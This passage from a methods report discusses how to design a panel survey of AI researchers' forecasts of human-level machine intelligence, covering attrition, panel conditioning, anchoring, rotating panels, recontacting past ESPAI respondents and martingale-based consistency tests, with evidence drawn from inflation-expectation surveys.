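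Finally, panelists should say what changed their minds and when they learned of it. This is the most direct way to tell a sound response from a late correction. For example, a panelist who raises her forecast in 2023 and cites GPT-4 is responding to new information, while one who cites a result from 2019 is making a late correction. People sometimes invent reasons for a change after making it, so the organisers should also ask in each wave which recent results panelists have heard of. They could then check whether a panelist knew about a result a year before she cited it.

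### People who leave the panel

The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, in which American household heads answer questions every month for up to a year, gives an idea of how many people a panel can lose. *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2014 the organisers invited 3,582 people who had said they were interested, and 46% of them never completed the first survey. Of those who did, 26% didn't complete a second, but few left after that, and 58% completed all twelve.

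If AI researchers behaved the same way, organisers who wanted 300 people to finish would need about 520 to start. Paying more might not help. In the New York Fed's early tests, 66% of people offered $15 per survey completed the first one, compared with 56% of those offered $20, although the $20 group came from an older list.

Attrition distorts the average revision only if the people who leave would have revised differently from those who stay. If a quarter of a panel leaves, and these people would have raised their probabilities by 8 points less than the others, the measured revision will be 2 points too high. Comparing the first answers of leavers and stayers gives a hint of such differences but doesn't show how the leavers' views changed later. To find out, the organisers could offer a random selection of leavers a large payment for one last short survey.

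### People who change because of the survey

Being in a panel can also change what people think. *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations* (Kim and Binder, 2023) measured this effect in the New York Fed's data. It included only people who completed all twelve surveys, so that attrition wouldn't affect the results, and controlled for fixed differences between people and for changes over time. Respondents lowered their forecast of inflation over the next year by 1.2 percentage points after the first survey and by 2.6 points by the twelfth. Their uncertainty fell by 34%. Households usually expect too much inflation, so their forecasts became more accurate.

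*Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area* (Gautier and Montornès, 2025) analysed more than 950,000 responses to a similar survey by the European Central Bank. Forecasts fell by about 2 points after a year, but improved forecasting explained only about half of the fall. Long-standing respondents were also more likely to say that prices would stay the same, and they spread their probabilities over fewer outcomes, perhaps to finish sooner.

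AI researchers know far more about AI than most households know about inflation, and Kim and Binder found smaller effects among better-informed people. But few ESPAI respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so being asked might well prompt them to read about it. Gautier and Montornès cite work by Clements showing that even members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters report less uncertainty as they gain experience of the survey.

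Experienced respondents may also react differently to news, which matters even more for a study of updating. Kim and Binder found that when oil prices halved between July 2014 and February 2015, new participants' inflation expectations responded to petrol prices about 50% more strongly than those of the most experienced participants. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, new participants expected average inflation of 11.5%, while those who had answered before expected 2.4%. If panelists react to AI news this differently from their colleagues, their revisions will be a poor guide to how the profession updates.

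### Anchoring on an earlier answer

Panelists may also stay close to their previous answers. Suppose someone said 30%, now believes 50%, and always answers halfway between her previous answer and her present belief. If her belief stays at 50%, she will answer 40%, then 45%, then 47.5%. By Nordhaus's test she is slow to update, even though her belief had already moved all the way to 50% when she answered 40%.

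Kim and Binder found that experienced respondents revise their forecasts much less often. These respondents may be anchoring on their earlier answers, may have learned enough to need fewer revisions, or may be saving effort. The organisers of an AI panel could find out more by reminding a random half of the panelists of their earlier answers. If the reminded half revise less, earlier answers are influencing later ones. If the two halves revise equally, the reminders do no harm, although panelists who remember their answers could still be anchoring on them.

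### How a rotating panel separates these effects

A fixed panel also becomes outdated as researchers enter and leave the field. If a fifth of active AI researchers left each year and newcomers replaced them, only a third of the original population would still be active after five years. The panel would still show how its members update, but it would no longer represent the field.

A rotating panel avoids this by taking in new members each round. It also keeps some of a fixed panel's precision while burdening respondents less, as Cantwell explains in *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*. The New York Fed uses this design for a panel of about 1,200 members, who stay for up to twelve months, with roughly equal numbers joining and leaving each month (*Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE): Frequently Asked Questions*). New and experienced members therefore answer the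 same questions at the same time, after the same public news.

Suppose an AI panel worked like this and produced the following average probabilities of HLMI by 2050:

| | Answer in 2027 | Answer in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in 2027 and stayed (75%) | 30% | 42% |
| Joined in 2027 and left (25%) | 22% | none |
| Everyone who joined in 2027 | 28% | none |
| Joined in 2028 | none | 38% |

The stayers rose by 12 points, but the first-time respondents of 2028 were only 10 points above those of 2027, at 38% compared with 28%. In 2028 the stayers were 4 points above the newcomers. Attrition accounts for 2 of these points, because the stayers were already 2 points above their whole group in 2027, and having been in the panel accounts for the other 2.

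This calculation assumes that stayers and leavers would have revised equally if nobody had surveyed them, and that the 2028 newcomers resemble the people who joined in 2027. The organisers can make the second assumption hold by recruiting two years' worth of people in 2027 and choosing at random who starts in 2028. In 2028 they should also add researchers who have only just begun to publish. These researchers and the delayed starters would both be answering for the first time, so a difference between their answers would show how the field's membership is changing.

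The newcomer group also needs to be large enough for small effects to show. With 50 newcomers and 250 experienced members, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of almost 5 points, so the organisers could not reliably detect a 2-point effect. They could pool data from many waves, as Kim and Binder did, or draw the newcomers from ESPAI. In that case, AI Impacts could keep inviting every recent author and also follow a few hundred past respondents. Elkasabi and colleagues call this combination a split panel.

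The organisers should publish newcomers' answers separately, because the survey's overall average can mislead even when the panel rotates steadily. Armantier and colleagues argue that steady rotation keeps the panel's mix of experience constant, so changes in its median should reflect real changes in belief. This would be right if experience always had the same effect, but Kim and Binder show that the effect varies and was larger when inflation was falling in 2015.

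Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2025), in *What's happening with inflation expectations?*, show how much such choices can matter. The New York Fed reported low, stable inflation expectations while the University of Michigan's consumer survey reported high ones. Gorodnichenko and Coibion recalculated the New York Fed's results using only first-time respondents, means instead of medians, and single forecasts instead of probability questions. The results then matched the other surveys, at around 5% to 6%. Because they made all three changes at once, we can't tell how much of the gap came from respondents having taken the survey before.

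The Michigan survey interviews people at most twice, six months apart. Kim and Binder found that repeat respondents' forecasts were only 0.3 points lower on average, probably because a long gap gives people time to forget the survey. But two interviews provide only one revision per person, so an AI panel would do better to survey people every six months for two or three years.

Michigan's figures also show why returning respondents are easier to recruit than new ones. Hsu (2024), in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release*, announced that the survey would keep its rotating panel while moving from telephone to web. Ricottone, in *Surveys of Consumers Technical Report*, notes that the planners wanted 125 new and 90 returning respondents a week, and assumed that 3% of new people and 48% of returning ones would reply. They would therefore need to invite about 4,200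 new people and fewer than 200 returning ones each week.

### Recontacting past ESPAI respondents

AI Impacts could learn something without building a new panel by first searching its records for people who answered in both 2022 and 2023, since their forecasts from before and after ChatGPT may already exist. However, ESPAI assigns its questions at random, so only about one in five returning respondents would have answered the same HLMI question in the same framing both times. About 62% of respondents gave usable HLMI answers in each round, and half of those who did so twice would have switched framing.

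Writing to past respondents again would avoid this problem, because the organisers could give everyone the version they saw before. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* now reports the results of the 2024 round, so there are four groups to contact. When the 2016 respondents were contacted again in 2019, 24% replied. At that rate, the 1,714 people who gave HLMI forecasts in 2023 would provide about 410 matched pairs, which would cost about $20,000 at $50 each. With the standard deviation and correlation assumed earlier, the average revision would have a standard error of just over 1 point.

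Recontacting past respondents produces only one revision per person, spread over several eventful years. Someone who responded in 2022 and answers again today has seen ChatGPT and everything since, so her reaction to ChatGPT can't be separated from her reaction to later events. The people who reply may also be unusually interested in the subject.

### Asking people how their views have changed

A recall question is even cheaper, because any survey can ask respondents what probability they would have given two years ago. But people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. An expert who went from 20% to 50% but remembers starting at 35% will report only half of her actual revision. Others may exaggerate their revisions because it is more interesting to say that ChatGPT astonished them.

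Recall questions would be more useful in a recontact study, where the organisers could ask past respondents what they had said before and compare their answers with the record. If people typically remembered only half of their revision, researchers could roughly correct other people's recollections. The correction might not suit people who had never written down a forecast, since they would have less to remember.

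### Asking what people expect to answer next year

The third option tests the martingale rule directly. The organisers ask each respondent for their current probability of HLMI by 2050 and the probability they expect to give in a year. A rational forecaster should give the same number for both.

This test is unreliable because anyone can pass it by repeating her first number without thinking, and a rational person may fail it if she takes the question to be about her most likely answer. The forecaster in the report's first example, who is at 40% but will most likely drop to 30%, would then say 30%. Such questions easily confuse people, as LEAP found when it asked panelists to predict each other's answers.

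A better version names a possible event. Suppose someone gives HLMI by 2050 a 30% chance. The organisers ask how likely it is that a household robot able to cook and clean unaided will go on sale within a year, and what she would think about HLMI in each case. She gives the robot a 40% chance, and says she would go to 60% if it appeared and 25% if it didn't. Her expected probability is

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 39%,

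so her answer of 30% is 9 points too low by her own account. This takes only one survey, and she can't pass by repeating a number.

It still tests only whether her beliefs are consistent today. She may be wrong about how she would react, and noticing an inconsistency may change her forecast. To learn how she actually updates, the organisers would have to return in a year, check whether the robot had gone on sale, and compare her new forecast with the 60% or 25% she had predicted.
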